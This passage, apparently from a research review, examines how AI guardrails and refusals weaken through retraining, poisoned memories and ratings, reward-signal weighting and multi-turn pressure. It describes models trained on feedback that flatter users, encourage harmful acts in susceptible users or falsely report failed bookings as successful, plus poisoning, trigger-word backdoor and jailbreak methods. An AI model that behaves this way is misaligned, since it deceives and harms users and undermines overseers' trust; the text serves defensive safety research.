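The role-play update made the guardrail looser. Before the update, it was strict enough to catch nearly all the harmful requests, but it also blocked two thirds of the harmless role-play. Its F1 score was still 84, so a guardrail can have a respectable F1 score despite a very high false-alarm rate. Ming and colleagues do not report how often the guardrail blocked ordinary customers before and after the update.

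They argue that having a person confirm each threat makes the pipeline hard to poison. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Noticing that an update is needed

Ming and colleagues compared their pipeline with AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that retrains when incoming messages look statistically unusual. AdaptiveGuard never retrained for two of the six threats, both of them forms of misinformation, because those messages were written in ordinary language.

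Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) show in *DriftGuard* that moderation models have the same problem. They trained a toxicity classifier on older online comments from the public Civil Comments dataset and tested it on comments from 2017. Their overall measure, which compared short letter sequences in the two sets of comments, came to 0.08, far below the 0.30 that would have triggered an update.

More specific measures did trigger one. The share of comments attacking people for their identity had risen by 3.3 percentage points, and the share of all comments that were toxic but that the classifier missed had risen by 1.2 points.

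The contrast depends partly on where the researchers set the thresholds. When they switched to a very different collection, containing hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers, the overall measure reached only 0.28, which was below the threshold. The threshold is probably too high if it misses such a large change. The finding that a small overall change can hide a rise in one kind of harm doesn't depend on the threshold.

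Xin and colleagues then retrained the classifier on 800 examples, chosen mostly from those it was likely to get wrong. On Civil Comments, the share of toxic comments it caught rose from 84.5% to 87.8%. The false-alarm rate implied by their accuracy figures stayed at about 21%, so this was a real improvement. On the hate-speech collection, the share caught rose from 71% to 85%, but the implied false-alarm rate also rose, from about 63% to 71%, so part of the gain came from blocking more text overall, including harmless text.

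They also conclude that retraining on difficult examples works better than retraining on random ones, but their numbers don't support a firm comparison. On Civil Comments, they report that the classifier retrained on random examples caught a smaller share of the toxic comments than the one retrained on difficult examples but also missed fewer of them, which is impossible if both were tested on the same set.

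Missed toxic comments would also be harder to count in a live system. The researchers used correct labels that came with the data, but a platform would have to wait for human reviewers or rely on rougher signs, such as disagreement between models.

### Storing lessons instead of retraining

Some guardrails keep the model frozen and store written safety lessons in a memory that the model reads before deciding. A later section covers memories that help an agent do its tasks. A stored lesson can take effect quickly, and people can read and delete it, but if lessons come from users, users can also add bad ones.

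*AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores safety checks for an agent's actions. Before the agent moves a file, for example, the guardrail might check that the move won't overwrite another file. One language model revises the stored checks and adds new ones, and another deletes any that are wrong, redundant or likely to block legitimate actions. The system doesn't use user reports, so it relies on the second model's judgement to catch bad checks.

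To test that judgement, Luo and colleagues initially filled the memory with random, irrelevant checks. When the guardrail processed the same action repeatedly, the stored checks became close to the correct ones after about four rounds. But irrelevant checks are easier to spot than plausible ones written by an attacker. The order of the cases also mattered when the guardrail used a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini. Its accuracy averaged 73% and varied by about eight points between orders, so an attacker who could choose which cases came first might have some influence.

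LiSA, a guardrail from researchers at Google and Seoul National University, relies on user reports. A language model turns the reported mistakes into general policies (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). If customers of the online shop reported refused refunds as mistakes, LiSA might write a policy that allows late refunds on faulty cameras.

LiSA uses a general policy only after enough reports support it. It starts by treating every possible accuracy for the policy, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After s reports that support the policy and c that contradict it, the probabilities follow a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution. The fifth percentile of this distribution must be at least 0.55, which means there is at least a 95% probability that the policy's true accuracy exceeds 0.55.

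With no contradictions, the fifth percentile is

0.05^(1/(s + 1))

One supporting report gives 0.22, four give 0.549 and five give 0.61, so the policy takes effect at the fifth report. If one report contradicts the policy, it needs about seven supporting reports to take effect.

To test this, Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use and randomly reversed 20% of the reported corrections. LiSA's F1 score (from 0 to 1) fell from 0.962 to 0.917, still well above the 0.818 that the same guardrail scored without memory. Without the evidence requirement, LiSA scored only 0.854.

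Random errors are easier to withstand than a campaign, because they partly cancel out, while a campaign's reports all push in the same direction. The rule also counts every report separately, even if one person files several. In the experiments, a new policy got credit for every report from that day with the same corrected verdict, even if the reports were about different subjects. So five customers demanding five different refunds could put a lenient policy into effect immediately if nobody reported the opposite mistake that day.

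LiSA also writes narrower rules, exempt from the evidence requirement, where similar cases have received opposite verdicts. One false report that resembles an honest one could be enough to create such a rule. However, the model receives the number of reports supporting and contradicting the rule, and may disregard the rule.

### The poisoning test on Membrane

Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMBRANE*, designed a guardrail to avoid over-refusal, which is common when a guardrail's memory contains only attacks. Each lesson stored in Membrane's memory describes when to block a kind of request and when to allow a harmless one that looks similar. Before the guardrail decides, a language model discards any retrieved lessons that don't apply. Membrane was also tested against deliberate poisoning.

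The researchers built a memory from 80 harmful requests and their harmless counterparts, then added poisoned lessons at rates of 10% and 20%. They simulated one attacker who could influence only the feedback that Membrane learned from, and another who knew the format of the lessons and could write them directly into the memory. Each attacker tried both to get harmful requests through and to get harmless ones blocked. The table shows the results at the 20% rate.

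| Attacker | Attack success rate when trying to loosen the guardrail | False-alarm rate when trying to tighten it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 10.8% |
| Controls the feedback | 2.5% | 15.4% |
| Writes to the memory | 2.1% | 32.1% |
| Writes to the memory, but unchecked lessons count for a tenth as much | 2.1% | 10.8% |

Attack success never rose by more than half a point, but false alarms nearly tripled in the worst case. Like the SpamBayes attackers, these attackers were better at making the guardrail refuse legitimate requests than at getting prohibited ones through. Giving unchecked lessons less weight removed the effect, because the guardrail then never retrieved the poisoned lessons.

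Neither attacker was fully adaptive. The one who controlled the feedback couldn't see the memory, and Membrane retrieved that attacker's lessons only 2% to 8% of the time, which may be the main reason the attack success rate was low. An attacker who wrote lessons to match one particular request might succeed more often.

Choi and colleagues also leave out an attacker who knows the guardrail's instructions and exploits the part of a lesson that says what to allow. That part distinguishes Membrane from earlier designs, so this attack would be the most informative one to test next.

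Even honest feedback made Membrane stricter. In 12 further tests, it faced a stream of attacks of a kind missing from its memory and learned as it went. Its overall score rose clearly in 11 of the tests, but its false-alarm rate also rose clearly in 11. In the most extreme case, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 35%, while the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 17%.

Choi and colleagues retrained the guardrail's underlying model on the examples that Membrane would have stored, then tested the retrained model and Membrane on unfamiliar attacks. The retrained model let through 0.9% of the attacks, compared with 12.7% for Membrane. But it also refused 17% to 20% of the harmless requests, while Membrane refused 4% to 5%.

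The difference was greater on harmless prompts from XSTest, which other researchers wrote. The model refused 16% of them before retraining and 52.5% after. A small update aimed at one set of attacks had made it stricter almost everywhere. Sangfor may have avoided this by retraining on all its earlier data each time and including harmless examples on the same topics, but Ming and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly.

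### Retraining from written rules

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from examples generated from written rules. When a new danger appears, the developers edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. This approach falls between freezing a guardrail and letting it learn from traffic.

*Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the developers used material from contractors instead of customers' chats for additional harmless examples. A user therefore can't get text into the training data by sending a lot of it, or change a label by complaining. In one test, the developers wrote new rules on chemical weapons and trained classifiers on them. The protected model refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that had been kept out of the training data, compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation and slightly increased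 refusals of ordinary users.

The drawback is that developers can't fix a weakness until somebody finds it, so Anthropic pays outsiders to look. Cunningham and colleagues report that further testing of the first system revealed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter the parts of a harmful request through a longer, harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer. The old system used one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers, so a disguised answer could seem harmless on its own. The replacement checks each answer together with the request.

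Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on its replacement. The replacement's rate is about half the old one, but testers would find two or fewer about one time in five even if nothing had improved. They found five in 569,000 attempts on the next version, which makes the improvement more convincing, although the bounties and test questions had changed by then.

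No paid tester found a single method that got fully detailed answers to all the test questions from that version. With considerable effort and automated tools, experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most questions in a field. Both results concern evasion, since the classifier wasn't learning from either group and so neither could poison it.

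Developers can still use live traffic to measure how a guardrail performs. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real conversations without letting it block anything, to see how often it would have done so. Bursztein recommends the same kind of trial for retrained classifiers. This lets developers learn about false alarms without giving users any control over the training.

### Which safeguards have faced an attacker

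The guardrails in this section use several safeguards against bad updates, but the researchers tested few of them against someone trying to cause one.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | Tested against deliberate poisoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Less weight for unchecked lessons | Returned Membrane's error rates to about normal | Yes, but not by a fully adaptive attacker |
| A model that discards irrelevant lessons | Removed 33% to 44% of the poisoned lessons that Membrane retrieved | Yes, with the same limit |
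| A minimum number of supporting reports | Reduced the harm from random false reports in LiSA | No |
| A second model that deletes bad checks | AGrail recovered from irrelevant checks | No |
| Human confirmation of each new threat | In use at Sangfor | No |
| A fixed test before release | In use at Sangfor, where older threats stayed covered | No |
| Separate monitors for different harms | Detected a change that an overall measure missed, using past data | No |
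| Training only on examples written from rules | In use at Anthropic | No, but users have no direct way to add training data |

Two safeguards from the previous section are missing from both the table and the tests of LiSA and Membrane. Bursztein proposed limiting how much any one user can contribute, which is relevant to LiSA because it counts reports regardless of who sent them. Kloft and Laskov tested a rule that halts updates when false alarms rise, which is relevant to Membrane because its attackers succeeded mainly in raising false alarms.

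## Refusals trained on users' ratings

A chatbot's own refusals can also change between versions if the developer trains it on users' ratings of its answers. This can happen without an attacker, and the size of the change depends partly on how much weight the developer gives the ratings.

### How much weight on ratings a refusal can survive

Suppose the online shop's assistant learns from two reward signals, one set by the developer and one based on customers' ratings. With invented numbers, refusing the late refund scores 1 on the developer's signal, because it follows the 30-day policy, and −1 with customers. Granting it scores 0 and 1. If customers' ratings carry a share w of the weight and the developer's signal carries the rest, the combined scores are:

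- Refusing: (1 − w) × 1 + w × (−1) = 1 − 2w
- Granting: (1 − w) × 0 + w × 1 = w

Refusing scores higher only when w is below one third. It scores 0.36 against 0.32 at w = 0.32, and 0.30 against 0.35 at w = 0.35. This small increase in the weight reverses which response training favors.

The model's behavior changes less abruptly than this, because developers usually add a penalty for moving the model far from where it started. If the penalty has strength β, the best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of refusing by e^((1 − 3w)/β), where 1 − 3w is the score for refusing minus the score for granting. The table shows the result for a model that refused 90% of the time before training, with β = 0.1.

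| Weight on users' ratings (w) | Score for refusing | Score for granting | Share of requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 99.8% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 96% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6% |

Raising w from 0.1 to 0.3 makes little difference, but raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 removes nearly all the refusals. A developer who raised w in steps and saw no harm from the first few could easily expect the next one to be safe too.

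The threshold also depends on the request. Say refusing scores d points higher than complying on the developer's signal and u points lower with users. Refusing then has the higher combined score while w, the weight on users' ratings, is below d/(d + u). For the late refund, d is 1 and u is 2, so the threshold is about 0.33. For a request to help with a serious crime, the developer might set d at 4, and users might mind a refusal less, so that u is 1 and the threshold is 0.8. As w rises, the model should therefore stop refusing mild requests first, and a test made up only of clearly dangerous requests could miss the change.

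### What users think of refusals

The low user score in this example is realistic. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people see two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, and many of the rest were ties. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Both models got the same prompt, so harder prompts alone don't explain the gap.

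Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, so voters seem to dislike ethical refusals for reasons beyond the missing answer. Voters were more forgiving when the prompt was clearly sensitive, which fits the smaller u for dangerous requests.

Users' reactions to a refusal also depend on how it is worded. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), adding an explanation to infrequent refusals raised users' average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, still far below the same group's average of 3.21 across all responses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to judge different ways of handling a risky question. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

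If better wording raised the customers' score for refusing a refund from −1 to −0.2, the threshold for w would rise from 33% to 45%, so the developer could give ratings more weight without losing the refusal. If training instead moves a model from refusing to answering in part, the guardrail has loosened, even if the developer is happy with the result.

Thumbs and votes aren't the only signals that can count against refusals. Some users also leave after one, as Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found.

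### Heart reactions at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how much weight real users' reactions had in training a chatbot. People who use Meta's chatbot can put a heart on a response, though only about 0.1% of responses get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million responses, a tenth of which had hearts. They then used its predictions as a reward signal to train the chatbot.

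The reward model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores because users seldom reacted to them with a heart. The researchers tried filtering out the training examples that caused this, but it barely helped, so they kept the examples and relied on a separate safety signal to protect refusals.

They trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions.

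This is evidence that ratings and safety conflict, but it doesn't show a refusal threshold. Han and colleagues don't report refusal rates, and tripling the weight on hearts made little further difference to safety. Part of the fall may also have come from devoting less of the training to safety, since they describe the three goals as sharing a fixed budget. They conclude that the model largely kept its safety.

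The design could still weaken refusals, because each reward signal scored responses to its own set of prompts. The safety signal scored responses to adversarial prompts, and the heart signal scored responses to prompts from ordinary users. If an ordinary user's prompt called for a refusal, only the heart signal scored the response, and it tended to give refusals lower scores.

The highest-weighted version also said goodbye too often. Users tend to put hearts on friendly closing messages, so training favored them. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the model said it at every turn. Refusals can get worse in the same way, because training favors whatever predicts a good rating, whether or not it improves the answer.

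### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that users' ratings can favor agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

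Before release, the company's offline tests, which run a model on prepared prompts, generally gave good results, but none of the tests used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. Users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small number of them and compares their reactions. But A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so this one partly measured what the new signal had already trained the model to get.

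Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had reacted positively, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday, two days after the release was complete, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The episode is good evidence that a restraint learned in training can loosen without an attacker when a developer changes the mix of reward signals. It is much weaker evidence about refusals, because the restraint that loosened was on agreeableness and OpenAI did not report a measured fall in refusals of dangerous requests. OpenAI also blamed a combination of changes and did not measure how much ratings alone contributed.

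### When only a few users reward harmful answers

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found a more dangerous version of the problem by training chatbots on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Before this training, the chatbot was a safety-trained model with 8 billion parameters that responded appropriately almost every time.

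When all the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them after a few rounds of training. In another test, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement and the rest preferred good advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from details about their lives, and it encouraged the 2% but kept giving the others good advice.

Such a change would barely affect an average over all users. The models trained in this setting with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. An evaluator would have to include susceptible users in the fixed test cases to detect the drift.

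The researchers tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting, but they improved the model's scores on the standard tests. A developer relying on those tests could therefore have concluded that the remedy had worked.

The second remedy used another model to remove conversations with harmful answers before training. It often helped, but not always. In a booking setting, the model trained without the filter learned to tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. Adding the filter stopped this, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

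Language models played all the users, so the study can't show how often real people would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues got similar results with models of up to 27 billion parameters. The GPT-4o update followed about five months later and showed that real users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product. OpenAI's account doesn't report that the model targeted particular users.

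### From paid annotators to ordinary users

The first research on deliberate manipulation involved attackers with more access than a chatbot user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest annotator, someone the developer pays to compare answers. The annotator writes harmful prompts that contain a secret word and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is to produce a model that normally refuses harmful requests but obeys anyone who uses the word.

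The researchers simulated this with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. When they poisoned 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212 of them, the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher fell from about 75% to 44% on prompts containing the secret word. But the chatbot trained with that reward model still refused. The attack worked on the chatbot only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, or 3% if the poisoned ones all concerned a single topic.

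The second stage of training was harder to poison because the chatbot wrote the answers and the reward model scored them, so the attacker could no longer choose or label them. Rando and Tramèr also assumed that the developer used the same prompts in both stages and didn't check the labels, so a more careful developer might be harder to attack.

Developers often train models on public datasets of comparisons between answers. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added comparisons to such datasets to make a model mention a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola, favorably or unfavorably. With 1% to 5% of the comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. The attackers could write the answers as well as label them, which chatbot users normally can't do.

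### One user's ratings in the MIT study

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) removed that advantage. Its attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and rate the answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false answer and sometimes a correct one, then rates the false ones up and the correct ones down. The answers have to vary because the ratings can't reward a false answer the model never gives, and would change little if the model always gave it.

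The researchers, mostly at MIT, used two models with about 7 billion parameters each and report results mainly for one, Zephyr. They trained it on 2,000 rated examples, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection. They then asked it related questions without the attacker's instructions to see whether the effect carried over to normal use.

| What the attacker promoted | Share choosing it in a two-option test, after training | Result in open-ended answers |
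|---|---|---|
| False claims about made-up animals | 51% or 65%, depending on the version of the attack | The model went back to its usual answer |
| False financial news | 81% | The model went back to its usual answer |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% of answers contained the flaw |

Before training, the model chose the false claims about animals 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time, so the rise was large in both cases. But it was large only when the model had to pick between two given answers. In open-ended answers, the false claims and news had no lasting effect even with 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the model gave the false answer 16% of the time.

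In a different experiment, the study's researchers put false answers straight into the training data, which an ordinary user can't do, to find the most that this kind of training could achieve. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of two-option tests and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers.

Neither kind of attack damaged the model's general ability, so a developer who checked only that would have missed both. On a short test of knowledge across many subjects, the model scored 63.2% before the privileged attack and 62.9% after it. It scored about 60% after the ordinary user's attack, which the researchers also consider no meaningful loss.

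The training method mattered more than Hillel and colleagues suggest when they call two methods' results comparable. Most of the experiments used a method that learns from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and with it the attack on facts had an effect of 51% to 65%. With another common method, which learns from pairs of answers, the effect was only about 11% in the two-option test and 5% in open-ended answers.

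The researchers tested facts, news and code, not refusals. They suggest that the code attack worked best because the model could already write insecure code, so training only had to make it do so more often. If that explanation is right, refusals may be vulnerable too, since a model is often capable of answering a request it refuses. But the attacker would first have to get the model to comply some of the time. This is easier for a borderline request, which a model may answer on a second or third try, than for one it refuses every time.

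### Whether the attack would work on a large provider

A large provider pools ratings from millions of people, so one user supplies only a tiny share. The protection this gives depends on whether an attack needs a fixed share of the ratings or a fixed number. In a collection of a million ratings, the 5% that Rando and Tramèr needed would be 50,000, far more than one person is likely to supply. If 200 ratings were enough regardless of the collection's size, pooling would hardly help.

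Hillel and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. In the false-news experiment, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false story 73% of the time. They suggest that clean ratings on other subjects don't counteract the false answer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, also found that the number of malicious examples mattered more.

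Rando and Tramèr concluded the opposite, that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. They trained the chatbot for two passes over data that was 3% poisoned, so it saw more poisoned prompts than in a single pass at 5%. The attack worked, but less well than at 5%. This is weak evidence, because the second pass repeated the same examples instead of adding new ones.

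The SpamBayes attack suggests a way to reconcile the results. It worked because the attacker supplied most of the evidence about particular words. An attacker who rates answers about a made-up animal has a similar advantage, because no other user rates them. On a subject that many people rate, honest ratings could counteract the attacker's. Refusals are an exception, because honest users dislike many of them and may push the model in the same direction as the attacker.

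Providers can also filter ratings before training, for instance by removing repetitive prompts or accounts that rate unusually often. Hillel and colleagues didn't test such filters, and they acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate. They also trained the chatbot directly on the ratings. Meta instead trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to train the chatbot, and Rando and Tramèr found that this kind of two-stage training makes small attacks harder.

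The MIT study shows that someone with ordinary access can poison a small model if its developer trains directly on unfiltered ratings. It doesn't show that one person could weaken the refusals of a leading chatbot. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, lists thumbs-up ratings among the ways outsiders could gradually shift a model, but as a possibility rather than a documented case.

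### Limiting what one account can do

Bursztein recommends capping each user's training examples, and a similar cap could apply to ratings. If the cap were ten, an attacker who needed 200 ratings would need 20 accounts, which wouldn't be hard to get if accounts are for sale. The MIT study didn't test a cap.

A cap on numbers doesn't limit how much influence each rater can have. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can ruin the result of an existing training method. In their example, the rater exaggerates a preference about something no other rater cares about. The MIT attacker did much the same with made-up animals.

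One proposed method estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median. Suppose four raters' estimated preferences for granting late refunds are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and a dishonest fifth rater's is 50. The average is 10.24, but the median is 0.3, and it would stay 0.3 if the fifth rater reported 5,000.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can ever gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k raters can, in the worst case, do k times worse than the best possible result. The proof relies on a theorem that, roughly, a voting rule nobody can manipulate must either always follow one fixed voter's choice or choose between two fixed options. Both kinds of rule can leave most people badly off. Under extra assumptions, the median method avoids this loss, but it is then only approximately strategyproof.

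The method would be hard to use in a chatbot, because it needs enough ratings from each person to estimate their preferences, and most users rate very little. It also would not help with the problem at the start of this section, because if most customers honestly dislike being refused a refund, the median customer does too.

### Keeping ratings away from the refusal decision

Another defense is to train the reward model and the chatbot on data from different sources, so that poison in one doesn't reinforce poison in the other. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested part of this idea by having a clean reward model choose among a poisoned chatbot's answers. It seldom chose answers that mentioned the attacker's target until most of the available answers did. They didn't train the chatbot on those choices, so the result is indirect evidence that separating the data would work. The defense also assumes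 that at least one source is clean, and honest ratings that penalize refusals would bias a reward model even without poison.

A more direct approach is to first reject every response that breaks the policy, then use ratings only to choose among the rest, instead of adding ratings and safety scores together. With this rule, no value of w can make granting the late refund score higher. To stop their model from saying goodbye so often, Han and colleagues similarly suggest counting a heart only if the response was also helpful, but they didn't test this.

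The rule depends on correctly identifying which responses break the policy, which is easy for the 30-day limit but harder for harmful advice. Williams and colleagues used a filter for a similar purpose, but in the booking setting the model learned a subtler form of manipulation that often got past it.

### Tests that can block a release

Developers can also refuse to release a model that fails a behavioral test. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over problems with behavior such as deception or personality, even when A/B tests looked good. It hadn't yet shown that the new process would catch a similar failure.

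For refusals, the fixed test cases should include mild requests, since refusals of those are likely to weaken first. They should also vary what the model knows about the user, because a model can behave well with most people and badly with a few. Neither measure would reveal the backdoor Rando and Tramèr planted to an evaluator who didn't know the secret word, because their model stayed safe on prompts without it.

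## Refusals that give way within one conversation

Training on ratings changes a model's refusals from one version to the next. But a refusal can also give way between one message and the next in a frozen model, because the model computes every reply from the whole conversation so far. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, write this as

r_t = f(p, h_{t−1}, u_t)

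Here f is the model, p is the operator's standing instructions, u_t is the user's message at turn t, and h_{t−1} is everything the user and the model wrote before it. The history is empty at turn 1, but by turn 30 it contains 29 messages and 29 replies. Even if the user then repeats the first request word for word, the model receives a different input and may respond differently.

When the camera customer first asks for a refund, the model's input contains the 30-day policy and one request. By the eighth request, it also contains the seven later requests and seven of the model's own replies, one of which may include a concession that the case sounds unusual.

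A refusal may give way within one conversation because earlier messages make the model more likely to comply, or because the model always had some chance of complying and each message is another attempt.

### Wearing down and repeated chances

Suppose the shop's model wrongly grants 3% of late refund requests, regardless of earlier messages. A customer who asks twenty times then has a 46% chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of succeeding at least once, even though the model hasn't drifted.

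If repeated requests do weaken the refusal, so that the chance of success rises by one percentage point each time, from 3% to 22%, the customer has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. But the shop can't tell from a single customer who succeeds on the fifteenth attempt whether the refusal weakened.

The 46% figure is also the most that repeated chances alone can produce, because it assumes that every customer's case is equally likely to succeed. If 3% of cases always succeed and the rest never do, asking twenty times still works only 3% of the time, and any mixture falls somewhere in between. A success rate above 46% therefore means that later attempts work better than the first, while a lower rate could come from repeated chances alone.

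Repeating an attack can add far less risk than it would if every scenario were equally easy to attack. *BLINDSPOT*, a benchmark for agents that use tools, ran the same attack scenarios up to ten times in fresh conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the prohibited act in 3% of scenarios on a single run, and in 11% at least once in ten runs. If every scenario had a 3% chance of success on each run, the ten-run figure would have been 26%. For GPT-4o, the share rose from 23% to 51%, while equal chances would have given 93%. Some scenarios are evidently much easier to attack than others.

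A clean test of whether pushback wears a model down would send the same messages once in a single long conversation and once in separate short ones. None of the studies below does exactly that. *Jagged Judges* (2026) comes closest, because it compares asking a question repeatedly in new conversations with applying ten turns of pressure. The persona and long-context studies compare an empty history with a long one, but the user in them doesn't push back.

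### Agents that refuse and later comply

*BLINDSPOT* tests 13 models in conversations that average 14.7 turns. One model plays a user with a prohibited aim and adapts each request to the previous answer. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to summarize an internal sales report, then asks for customer records, and finally asks the agent to send the data outside the company, claiming that a manager approved it. *BLINDSPOT* checks whether the agent actually sent the data, since an agent can write a cautious reply and send it anyway.

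The post-refusal failure rate varied widely between models:

| Model | Attacks it refused at first | Post-refusal failure rate | False-alarm rate on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 8% | 17% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 27% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 52% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 20% | 60% | 33% |

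The models that gave way less often were better at telling prohibited actions from permitted ones. The three that gave way most often also blocked permitted tasks most often, so strictness alone doesn't explain why the others kept refusing.

The researchers call these results preliminary, and the figures for the steadiest models are slightly inconsistent. For four of them, the share of attacks that ended in failure after a refusal is larger than the total share that ended in failure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, these shares are 4% and 2%. The inconsistency is much too small to explain the gap between the steadiest and weakest models, but the order among the steadiest is uncertain.

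A high failure rate after a first refusal doesn't prove that the refusal weakened, because even a constant chance of failure adds up over many messages. If ten more messages follow the refusal, a constant 1% chance of failure per message gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure, and a constant 9% chance gives about 60%.

The same problem affects the finding that longer conversations expose more failures. GPT-4o carried out the prohibited act in 5% of attacks limited to one turn, 17% of those limited to eight turns and 22% of full-length ones. Eight independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would have given 34%. Many attacks also begin with harmless requests, so a late failure may only mean that the prohibited request came late.

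A more informative comparison is between simulated users who couldn't see the agent's replies and those who could. GPT-4o's failure rate rose from 11% of attacks to 22% when the user could see the replies. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 1% to 4%, and every other model's rose by at least half. So the user's response to a refusal matters, not only the number of attempts. But a user who reads the refusal can also pick a better argument, which might have worked just as well as an opening message.

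### Ten turns of objections

*Jagged Judges*, a study from Meta, tested nine models as judges, which classify text for other systems. Eight of its 14 tasks concerned safety or toxicity. The researchers first recorded each judge's verdict without any pressure, then repeated the question in fresh conversations, sometimes adding a string of random characters or swapping the order of two arguments. Depending on the model, 2% to 9% of verdicts changed.

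Next, they challenged each verdict for ten turns. In some runs, they repeated one tactic throughout. In others, a second model read the conversation and wrote a new argument each turn. The table shows how many verdicts differed from the original after one turn and after ten.

| Challenge | Two-option verdicts changed, turn 1 → turn 10 | Five-point ratings changed, turn 1 → turn 10 |
|---|---|---|
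| Mild doubt | 14.0% → 26.7% | 0.5% → 12.3% |
| A counterargument | 19.4% → 24.0% | 5.8% → 10.0% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 21.5% → 26.0% | 6.2% → 12.7% |
| Three invented reviewers who disagree | 32.3% → 43.5% | 22.0% → 39.6% |
| A persuader that adapts | 30.5% → 54.5% | 10.2% → 44.5% |

Repeating the first three tactics changed very few more verdicts after the second turn, and the invented reviewers changed few more after about the fourth. This suggests that each of these tactics can change only a limited set of verdicts. The adaptive persuader kept changing more verdicts through all ten turns, so new arguments were more effective than repetition.

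The clearest sign that repeated pushback wears a judge down is the effect of mild doubt on five-point ratings. One turn of doubt changed 0.5% of them. If each of ten turns had the same independent chance of changing a rating, at most about 5% would have changed, but 12.3% did. The researchers count a rating as changed only if it moves by at least two points, and they describe these changes as gradual. A judge can move that far by giving up one point and then another. A refusal might weaken in the same way, from a flat no to a partial answer to full compliance, though the study didn't test refusals.

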